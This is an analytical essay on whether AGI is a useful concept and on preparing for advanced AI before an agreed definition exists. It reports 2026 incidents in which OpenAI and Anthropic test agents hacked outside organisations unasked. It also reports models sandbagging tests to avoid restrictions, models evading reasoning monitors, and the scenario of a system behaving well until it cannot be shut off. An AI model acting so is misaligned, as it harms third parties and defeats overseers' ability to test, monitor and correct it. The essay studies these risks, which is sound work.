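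An incident in 2026 seems to weaken the distinction between capability and power. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* recounts that a group of OpenAI agents went rogue during testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had given the agents that power, but they were good enough at breaking into computers to take it. A defender of the distinction could reply that OpenAI set the test conditions and that better containment would have kept the agents harmless. Even if so, containment has to improve as agents become more capable, so an agent's power depends partly on its capability.

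The incident happened before Brockman's announcement, which supports the claim that AGI is not the thing to watch for. Yoshua Bengio had warned in February 2026 that AI with uneven abilities could become dangerous without any AGI moment, according to Rediff's *AGI Dream 'Meaningless'* (2026). Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, agrees that AI only has to surpass people at enough things, not match them at everything, to be very useful or very dangerous.

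In *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), OpenAI also gave up the idea of a "discontinuous moment" when AI would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. This changes what counts as being careful. If such a moment is coming, developers can learn little from current systems about the one that matters, so the best they can do is practise by treating current systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI did this when it initially held back GPT-2. If progress is continuous, developers can release each system, watch what goes wrong and use what they learn to make the next one safe. The second view suits a company that sells access to its models, but it could still be correct.

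*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that forecasters usually call progress "continuous" when it follows the trend in past data. Such a trend can be smooth and still very steep. Suppose the danger from AI doubles every four months and a safeguard takes a year to build. The danger will grow eightfold in that year, so engineers have to start when it is one eighth of the level that worries them. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, makes this objection to waiting for visible harm. He also warns of "phase changes" between models, after which the old precautions stop working.

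OpenAI has since run into a similar problem. Its main way of catching misbehaviour is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, reports that this method is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. Lessons from monitoring one generation of models may therefore be of limited use for the next.

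The best reason to expect abrupt change is that AI now helps to improve AI. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a summary of the thinking behind Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety, assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly as long as computing power and research effort grow smoothly. But it also allows that AI could speed up research so much that developers have very little time to notice problems and react. Both can be true. If a system's ability doubles every 12 months, four doublings take 48 months. If each doubling speeds up research enough to halve the time until the next one, the same four take 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 months, or 22.5 months. The system passes through every intermediate level in both cases, but in the faster one the last two doublings take less than five months.

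Nobody knows whether the feedback is that strong. Narayanan and Kapoor point to possible limits on it, including the cost of computing, the need to collect data from the real world, and researchers' habit of crowding into popular ideas. They admit they could be wrong, and they want early warning of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. Pachocki strongly expects that the recent speed of progress could continue into this stage, but he bases this on internal results that outsiders can't check.

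Even if he is right, AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, because definitions of AGI are about breadth of ability and this danger depends mostly on skill at AI research. A system might automate AI research while being unable to do most other jobs, or it might match people at most jobs but add little to AI research.

### Whether future risks distract from present ones

In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a demand that *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes. They worried that people have limited attention and that stories about AGI are more exciting than stories about, for example, a biased hiring program. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar says that stories about AGI are easy to tell, but that this does not mean AGI poses the greatest risk. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at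 Berkeley, told Science News in *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* that a focus on imminent AGI could obscure AI's current effects on society.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. In one version, talk of existential risk (the risk that humanity will die out or permanently lose control of its future) increases hype and investment, which then distracts people from the harm AI does today. Both steps are doubtful. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the alarm, and more investment does not have to mean less concern about harm.

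*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests whether the distraction happens in individual readers. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read about present problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that only the content would differ between groups.

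Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter if they happened. The catastrophic headlines had these effects:

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
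| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a change at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The researchers adjusted it upwards because they tested many outcomes. The usual cut-off is 0.05.

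The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but there is little sign that they made people less worried about present harms. The only hint of such an effect is in Study 2, where the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points, narrowly missing the cut-off for statistical significance. The same rating rose slightly in Study 3, which had more participants and asked each of them about every harm instead of one chosen at random. Those participants also considered present harms more likely than catastrophic ones, whichever headlines they had read.

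This is good evidence that frightening headlines do not make readers stop caring about bias or job losses. It is less direct evidence about the word AGI, because the headlines were about catastrophe in general. Reading five headlines is also very different from following the news for years. More basically, people can rate two problems as serious without choosing between them, but institutions have limited money, space and time. If a foundation gives $10 million to one problem, it cannot give that money to the other. A newspaper can fit only a few stories on its front page, and a legislature that spends months on rules for future systems may not get round to automated welfare decisions.

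Later research has only partly filled this gap. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but says they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulation. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

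*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news reports focus more on concrete social harms than academic papers do. Misinformation, for example, ranked seventh among the risks in the papers but was more prominent in the news. Journalists were clearly still covering present harms, although a count of topics cannot show what they would have covered if nobody had been talking about AGI.

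Experts' concerns are spread widely too. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts could each choose the three risks, out of 24, that worried them most for the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%.

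Talk of catastrophe may not even hold people's attention very well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for getting them to act, while jobs and children were the strongest. Several of these researchers work for campaign groups, which have a practical interest in learning which messages work.

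Comparable evidence about funding and legislation is hard to find. A good study would track foundations' budgets or legislative committees' agendas from before ChatGPT's release, and compare those that took up AGI with similar ones that did not. The EU's AI Act restricts emotion recognition in workplaces and also regulates the most capable general models, which shows that lawmakers can address both kinds of risk at once. But it does not show what they would otherwise have done with the time they spent on general models.

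### AGI as the finishing line of a race

The idea of a single moment also makes it easier to think of AI as a race, because it gives the competitors a finishing line. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that if leaders believe the first country to build very advanced AI will gain a lasting advantage, each has a reason to skimp on safety, keep its work secret and distrust offers of cooperation. Talk of a race can have these effects even when the other side is not racing, because governments act on what they think their rivals are doing. They also warned that a real race could lead to armed conflict or give the winner too much power. Gubrud had made a similar argument in 1997 about automated arms production.

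In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. It described AGI both as AI at least as good as humans in all mental domains and as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The second description is much closer to superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody could tell when such a project had succeeded or how much more it needed to spend. They also doubt that winning would be worth much, because knowledge about AI spreads quickly between countries, Chinese companies are by their estimate at most 6 to 12 months behind American ones, and a lead of a few months hardly matters if economies take decades to absorb the technology. This argument is good on economic growth but weaker on national security, because they leave military AI out of their analysis,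 and a few months could matter a great deal in military uses.

The recommendation also assumes that China's government is racing, and the evidence for this is mixed. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, called for attention to a technology whose Chinese name can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". DeepSeek says it is aiming at AGI, but a company's goal is not government policy. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 was mostly about adoption, with a target of more than 70% use of AI agents and similar products by 2027. Ó hÉigeartaigh's *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) found little evidence that Beijing was racing to build superintelligence. A government could hide its intentions more easily than the enormous data centres it would need for such a race.

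Chinese commentators use the language of racing too. After news in July 2026 that the United States and China were planning talks on AI, Chinese state media said Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, Asia Times reported.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed during Trump's visit to China in May that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington in September, they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology, not just for machines that far exceed people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to the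 new name, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But the Chinese government's version of the agreement, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" wherever the American version uses "SI".

Trump's usage could cause confusion. If "superintelligence" covers all AI, the Future of Life Institute's proposed prohibition would apply to translation software. The agreement does not seem to depend on any threshold, so officials could discuss a cyberattack by an AI agent without first deciding whether the agent was AGI. They might still disagree about whether to use the channel. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) points out that it is unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other.

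Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement from the talks included this agreement. The meetings show that governments can talk about a race and still cooperate a little, but not that the race has slowed. Berkowitz notes that Trump has called beating China the main thing that matters.

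Americans in general seem less interested in that goal. In the Future of Life Institute poll, 60% thought competing with other countries was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, but 83% said the same of curing diseases. Competition ranked sixth of seven possible benefits, and nearly three quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development.

### Companies' warnings as evidence against them

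AI companies have presented very capable AI as both a goal and a danger, and their opponents now use the companies' warnings against them. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the nonprofits want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that the technology could threaten humanity.

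Such statements help plaintiffs because a company can't easily dismiss its own leaders as uninformed. Just before Astra's release, Sam Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". A few days later, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. But a judge might rule that warning about a danger does not make a business practice unfair, or that elected politicians should decide whether an industry stops. The companies can also argue that saying nothing would have been worse.

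On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). It accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also criticised Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

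The signers included the physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns against superintelligence, and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who has long been sceptical that AI will destroy humanity. Some were accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They could all sign because the main charge is inconsistency. Someone who thinks self-improving AI is safe can still object when a company calls it dangerous while hurrying to build it.

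Neither campaign has to define AGI, because one is about the most advanced models and the other is about self-improvement and broken promises. But both campaigns give executives a reason to say less in public. Under securities law, executives still have reason to disclose serious risks to investors, but a chief scientist has no duty to publish an essay about his doubts. If lawyers start to discourage such essays, outsiders will know less about what developers expect.

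## The argument for preparing before AGI arrives

If companies become more guarded about what they expect, everyone else will have less warning, and the amount of warning is central to the case for preparing for AGI early. Writers have been adding parts to this case since 1960. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. AGI could arrive within the period that institutions normally plan for.
2. Its worst outcomes would be grave and hard to reverse.
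3. Effective safeguards take years to build.
4. No agreed signal will give people enough warning to build them.
5. Some useful work is possible now.
6. Preparation should therefore begin before anyone is certain that AGI is coming.

A person can accept these premises without believing that AGI is near or even likely. But the conclusion depends on an unstated assumption that the early work is worth the resources it requires.

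Suppose, for illustration, that safeguards take five years to build and the first clear warning comes two years before AGI. If work starts at the warning, the safeguards will be ready three years too late. To finish on time, people have to start three years before the warning, before they have clear evidence to justify the work. But this assumes they can do the early work without knowing what the system will look like. If four of the five years' work cannot begin until the warning, starting early only cuts the delay from three years to two.

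### How soon AGI would have to arrive

Governments and companies often plan decades ahead. A new nuclear power station may run for sixty years, and pension funds make promises to people in their twenties. The argument for preparing therefore requires only a reasonable chance of AGI within a few decades. Most researchers' forecasts allow for that, although the dates vary with the wording of the question.

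Stuart Russell illustrated the case for early preparation in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) with an imaginary email. A superior alien civilisation writes to the United Nations to announce that it will arrive in thirty to fifty years, and gets an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Such a message would clearly call for an immediate response, even with decades to go. The analogy is less apt for AGI because nobody has received confirmation that AGI is on its way. People are also building AGI themselves, and could build it differently or stop.

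Earlier forecasts give some reason to doubt the case for preparing early. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" would more likely than not exist by the end of the century. A large safety programme begun that year would have studied programs that people wrote by hand, and little of its engineering would apply to models that learn from data. Such failed forecasts are a good reason to distrust any particular date, but they are weak evidence that AGI is still generations away, because machines now do so much of what Good's generation only imagined.

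Narayanan and Kapoor raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and more slowly in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. On this view, even very capable AI would change the world gradually enough for institutions to adapt.

Early adoption figures can be read either way. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 30% of American workers used general-purpose AI in December 2024 and 46% did so by the middle of the following year. It also notes that AI has spread faster in the United States than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count anyone who has tried a chatbot. They cite a 2024 estimate that AI assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

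The whole economy will probably change more slowly than the models do, but some dangers do not depend on wide adoption. A few people could misuse a model that most businesses have never used, and an agent can cause damage while its developer is still testing it. Slow adoption also delays defences. A hospital that needs ten years to adopt a diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace old software that attackers can exploit.

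In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect much faster change once AI can replace human researchers. They estimate that each year the computing power available for running AI grows about 2.5 times and the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold. Together these trends could multiply the number of AI researchers by 25 each year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. If humans and AI each contributed one unit of research effort in a given year, a year later humans would contribute about 1.05 units and AI 25, raising the total from 2 to about 26.

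MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of technological progress could take less than ten years. To show what this would mean for decisions, they imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.

The argument's weak point is the inference from more research effort to faster progress. In this example total research effort grows thirteenfold, but results would not come thirteen times as fast if the researchers had to share the same laboratories or wait for the same patients to recover. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that fields with slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, would speed up less than mathematics or computer science. Even progress three or four times as fast would strain institutions that already struggle to keep up.

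### Outcomes that are hard to reverse

In a 1960 essay, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener explained that people might not be able to correct a machine in time because it can act faster than they can understand what it is doing. Similarly, a car may hit a wall before its driver can see the danger and brake. Wiener concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

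Good described how the gap in speed could grow. An ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, a process he called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Most of the modern literature on alignment is about that condition.

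In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that developers might not discover that an AI system had goals they did not intend until it was too late. Such a system would have a reason to behave well until its developers could no longer switch it off. If so, good behaviour during testing would be weak evidence of good behaviour later.

Some of the abilities this would require have since appeared in experiments. Bengio and colleagues report that models now often recognise when someone is testing them. In some experiments, models did worse on tests of ability after researchers told them high scores would lead to restrictions. This is evidence that a test can mislead its designers, but it falls well short of showing that any model has a lasting plan. Experts still disagree about whether AI could permanently escape human control. Some consider human extinction plausible,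 while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch the problem first.

A mistake can also be permanent even if AI systems stay under human control. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall them after someone finds a dangerous use. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about a small group using advanced AI to take power and keep it, since a government that no longer depends on human workers or soldiers would be hard to remove.

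Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. They point out that a request for a persuasive email doesn't show whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, so training a model to refuse works badly. Email filters and bank checks can stop the fraud whichever model wrote the message. They also warn that government attempts to restrict powerful AI to a few trusted parties would concentrate power and create a single point of failure, making some of the worst outcomes more likely.

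For fraud and most cyberattacks, building resilience seems better than trying to make every model safe by itself. It works less well against harms society might not recover from, such as an engineered pandemic or a permanent seizure of power. But resilience is also a form of preparation, and stronger hospitals and better-protected power grids take years to build, so Narayanan and Kapoor's advice is as much a reason to start early as Bostrom's. Kapoor was one of the writers of the *International AI Safety Report* and Narayanan was a senior adviser, and the report has a section on resilience.

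### How long safeguards take

The claim that safeguards take years covers at least three kinds of work. Researchers need to learn how to align and monitor advanced systems, companies need to apply those methods, and governments need laws and trained staff. Bengio and colleagues note that major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

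Miles Brundage led OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which Fortune (2024) described as thinking about policies to help both the company and society prepare for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he said that neither the world nor any frontier lab was ready for AGI, but that whether they were on track to be ready in time was a separate question. OpenAI then disbanded the team and divided its members among other groups, according to ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI*.

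Brundage's caveat limits what we can conclude from his statement, because being unready now does not mean being behind schedule. His judgement supports early preparation only if the remaining work is slow, and there is better evidence that this is true of laws and institutions than of technical fixes.

AI might also shorten the work. If it could do safety research two and a half times as fast as people, the five years in the earlier example would fit into the two years of warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people can leave some problems for later systems to solve, but not problems that arrive before trustworthy AI does or that can be solved only beforehand. For example, rival countries might agree to share power while none of them knows who will be ahead, but once one country is ahead, it would have little reason to sign. Relying on AI to make AI safe also requires researchers to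 know which of its results to trust, which is part of the original problem.

Developers' other answer is to build safeguards as they go. OpenAI, for example, aims to learn from each release, and a company can limit the risk by starting with a small group of users. The main advantage is that real users expose faults that tests miss. In one study described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about the same on benchmarks as more reliable models.

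Fixing problems after they appear works well if someone notices the harm, the damage is small enough to repair, and the next model is similar enough for the lessons to carry over. A chatbot that gives bad tax advice meets all three conditions. A model that behaves differently under observation may fail the first, and one that helps somebody make a biological weapon fails the second. Companies also use their most capable systems internally before releasing them, so the public's experience is always with older systems.

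Incidents in 2026 showed this last limit. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its test agents had broken into Hugging Face and called the break-in an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026). Anthropic then found that its own models had entered the systems of three other organisations during tests. Gradual release could not have prevented any of this, because the damage happened during pre-release testing.

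The incidents are mixed evidence that safeguards take years. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) attributes Anthropic's breaches to misconfigured test environments. Engineers have known for decades how to seal off a computer, so the company needed more care, not a scientific breakthrough. It temporarily halted training, strengthened its security and reorganised some of the work, all of which was possible within months. Anthropic had also eased its usual safeguards to test what the models could do, according to Good Morning America's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations on their own* (2026). The tests therefore do not show how often the models would breach security in normal use.

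But an organisation that has known the solution for years and still fails to apply it is not ready in practice. The repairs also deal with the models' containment and do not explain why the models broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Pachocki admitted in September that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed for long, which suggests that this part of the work really is slow.

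### Whether anything will count as a warning

The best-known argument that no clear signal will come is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). It begins with an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to complete a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students alone in the room reported the smoke 75% of the time. When a student sat with two actors who ignored it, the figure fell to 10%. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody did anything, even when the smoke made them cough.

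Yudkowsky argues that a fire alarm mainly serves to make it socially acceptable to leave. Smoke coming under a door is better evidence of fire than an alarm, which is often set off by a drill or a fault. But once the alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving. He argues that AGI will have no equivalent, so people who wait until it is respectable to worry will wait too long.

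Yudkowsky also argued that experts cannot be relied on to predict a breakthrough. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was very unlikely, and by the end of 1942 he had produced one. These cases show that even the people closest to a technology can be badly wrong, but not how often, because Yudkowsky chose examples in which progress was faster than expected. In AI, many experts have instead expected progress to come sooner than it did.

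His prediction that there would be no clear alarm has held up well so far. People once suggested that AGI would be close when machines could play chess or Go, hold a conversation, make art or drive. Machines learned to do each of these without any general agreement that AGI was close. Gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 did not produce agreement, and neither did Greg Brockman's announcement of an AGI era a year later. Brockman's announcement was about as clear a signal as a company president can give, but much of the response was an argument about definitions.

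People may not need a clear warning that AGI is near before they act. By the end of 2026, governments were holding talks about AI incidents and legislatures had passed laws on the most capable models, although there was no agreement that AGI was near. Scattered evidence can evidently prompt some action, but it is harder to say whether it prompts enough action soon enough.

A warning shot is an event that makes a danger vivid, such as an AI system breaking out of a test, whereas a fire alarm would make it clear to everyone that AGI was about to arrive. The 2026 incidents were warning shots. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) covers the first one that a company disclosed and describes it as evidence that models are getting better at complex cyber operations, particularly without their safeguards. The incidents provide little evidence of how soon AI will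 match people across the full range of tasks.

The incidents do show how a warning can go unnoticed. Anthropic's earliest breach dated from April, but the company found it only in July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search through more than 141,000 test runs. Two of the three organisations told Anthropic that they had not detected the intrusion (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, which is easy to miss unless somebody is looking for it. A plan that relies on two years' warning should allow for the possibility that nobody might notice the warning for the first few months.

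The same events also give some support to the optimists. In Latané and Darley's terms, OpenAI was the person who mentioned the smoke. Once it had spoken up, Anthropic looked for similar problems and published what it found. Less than a week later, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* that the UK AI Security Institute had seen deceptive and harmful behaviour in its own tests. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, concluded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety. That seems right about warnings at least, since nobody outside Anthropic could have searched its records.

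### Working before the target is clear

If nobody knows what AGI will look like, early work might be wasted. The answer depends on the work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes six kinds:

- spread data centres and chip production across several democracies, so that no single group can control advanced AI
- make it more likely that the people in charge of the technology are competent and accountable
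- build AI tools that help people negotiate and make decisions
- remove rules that needlessly stop governments from using AI
- start designing laws for new questions, such as the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space
- help more people understand what may be coming

Some of these measures would be worthwhile even if AGI never arrived. A government that can use AI competently will run its tax office better, and accountable executives are good for any industry. Laws about property in space are much riskier, since lawmakers would be guessing about both the technology and the politics of a world that may never exist. Spreading chip factories across countries would also help with ordinary shortages, but it is extremely expensive.

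Researchers can also do technical work now, using existing agents, without guessing how AGI will be built. This work includes assessing the risk of losing control of AI and building secure facilities for testing it, both of which appear in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), an international list of research topics. After the July incidents, it is hard to dismiss secure testing as speculative.

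Rules are more likely than research to aim at the wrong thing. Some governments have based legal duties on the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model. This was reasonable when bigger training runs were the main source of progress. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now improve results by giving a finished model more computing power while it works on an answer. A model below the legal threshold could therefore be more capable than one above it. Once a rule exists, companies organise themselves around it and officials become attached to it, so a bad rule can stay in force after the reason for it has gone.

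The British scholar David Collingridge described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. By the time the need is obvious, change has become slow and expensive. His examples included the car. An early British royal commission thought the worst problem with cars was the dust they threw up from unsurfaced roads. It could hardly have foreseen suburbs where people need a car to live, and by the time that dependence was clear, millions of houses had been built in them.

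People cite Collingridge's dilemma both for and against acting early, because it has two halves. The royal commission example counts against writing detailed rules for AGI, and the suburbs example counts against waiting. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Applied to AI, this favours rules that expire unless legislators renew them, and limits that a regulator can update without a new law. It also favours keeping critical services able to run without any one company's model, because such dependence makes later change difficult.

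### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, describes a similar choice for governments, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". If they act before there is good evidence about a risk, they may adopt measures that are ineffective or even harmful. If they wait for conclusive evidence, society may be exposed to the risk in the meantime. More than 100 experts worked on the report, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It makes no policy recommendations, but it does say that managing the risk of losing control of AI could require substantial advance preparation.

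The dilemma differs slightly from Collingridge's, which was mainly about how hard a technology is to change once people depend on it. Bengio and colleagues are more concerned with the speed of research, because a model may be obsolete by the time anyone has properly studied its effects. They had already found a yearly report too slow, and in October 2025 they published an extra update. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, justified the update on those grounds.

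The 2026 edition is itself an example of the problem. It came out in February and covered evidence published before December 2025. At that time, agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that would take a person about half an hour, and the length of tasks they could handle had been doubling roughly every seven months. At that rate, half an hour would have become about an hour and forty minutes a year later. Agents now often finish jobs that would take a person a day or more. "Reliably" is a stricter standard than "often", so the comparison exaggerates the change, but the difference is too large for wording alone to explain.

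Bengio and colleagues also wrote that models that behaved worryingly in the laboratory typically failed in basic ways or were caught. Within six months, test agents had broken into real organisations, and some went undetected for months. The report's broader judgement, that current systems could not cause a loss of control, has held up better. The report defined loss of control as a situation in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and the July incidents fell far short of that.

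Governments also have options between the two sides of this dilemma. They can require developers to report serious incidents, or pay for independent tests, before deciding whether stricter rules are necessary. Such measures produce the missing evidence and are fairly easy to reverse. People who disagree about AGI can also support them. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think reducing uncertainty should itself be a goal of policy, support several. But some evidence comes only from the harm itself, so governments cannot use incident reports to estimate the frequency of a catastrophe that has never happened.

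### What early preparation is worth

Since the evidence will be incomplete, the decision requires comparing the cost of preparing with the probability of a disaster multiplied by the loss that preparation would avoid. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 trillion, a little less than the world produces in a year, and a programme of early work would cost $20 billion.

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe | Share of the loss avoided by starting now | Expected saving |
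|---|---|---|---|
| Early work is fairly effective | 2% | 10% | $200 billion |
| Early work mostly misses the target | 2% | 0.5% | $10 billion |
| Starting later would avoid 9% anyway | 2% | 1% | $20 billion |
| Catastrophe is a hundred times less likely | 0.02% | 10% | $2 billion |

On the most favourable assumptions, the programme is worth ten times what it costs. If most of the work misses its target, the programme loses money, even though the danger is just as great. If people could do nearly as well by starting later, starting early only breaks even. Advocates of preparation tend to concentrate on the size of the catastrophe, but their argument depends just as much on how much early work can achieve that later work can't.

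Narayanan and Kapoor object to this kind of calculation because nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability. The objection is serious, because if the possible loss is large enough, even a tiny invented probability will justify almost any expense, which makes the calculation a poor guide to policy. It has less force against cheap measures that would be useful anyway, such as securing a test laboratory, because nobody needs a precise probability to decide on them. It has much more force against measures such as halting AI development, where the costs are enormous and the right decision depends on the probability.

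False alarms waste money, and they can also cause harm and make people less likely to believe later warnings. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu pandemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people. The pandemic never came, several hundred of those vaccinated developed a rare paralysing illness, and the government stopped the programme. Afterwards it was harder to persuade people to take health warnings seriously. In a much milder case, OpenAI held back its GPT-2 model in 2019 because it feared the model could cause harm. It released the full version nine months later, and the harm did not follow. Critics still mention the episode when a developer calls a new model dangerous.

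Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg reviewed the swine flu programme for the government. One of their main criticisms was that officials had treated making the vaccine and giving it to people as a single decision. They did not conclude that officials should have ignored the threat. Officials could have made and stored the vaccine, then waited to see whether the disease spread. Much of the preparation for AGI can be divided in the same way. A government can train inspectors and work out how it would stop a dangerous training run long before it has to decide whether to stop one.

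## Preparing without an agreed definition

Plans are useful only if someone knows when to put them into effect. AGI is a poor trigger because people looking at the same model disagree about whether it qualifies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that a rule or contract that takes effect at AGI cannot work until someone settles the definition, a problem that OpenAI and Microsoft's expert panel would have faced. Research on how systems behave and the risks they pose can go ahead without an agreed definition. Companies and legislators have mostly chosen other triggers.

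### Capability thresholds

The leading companies use capability thresholds. A developer names a dangerous ability, tests each new model for it, and adds particular safeguards if the model has or might have it. The ability can be narrow, and nobody has to judge the model as a whole.

| Framework | Example of a threshold | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025 version) | "Critical" in cybersecurity: finding unknown flaws in well-protected systems and building working attacks on them, without human help | Safeguards during development as well as before release |
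| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2025 versions) | Giving significant help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a biological or chemical weapon | Filters that block such help, and better protection against theft of the model's weights |
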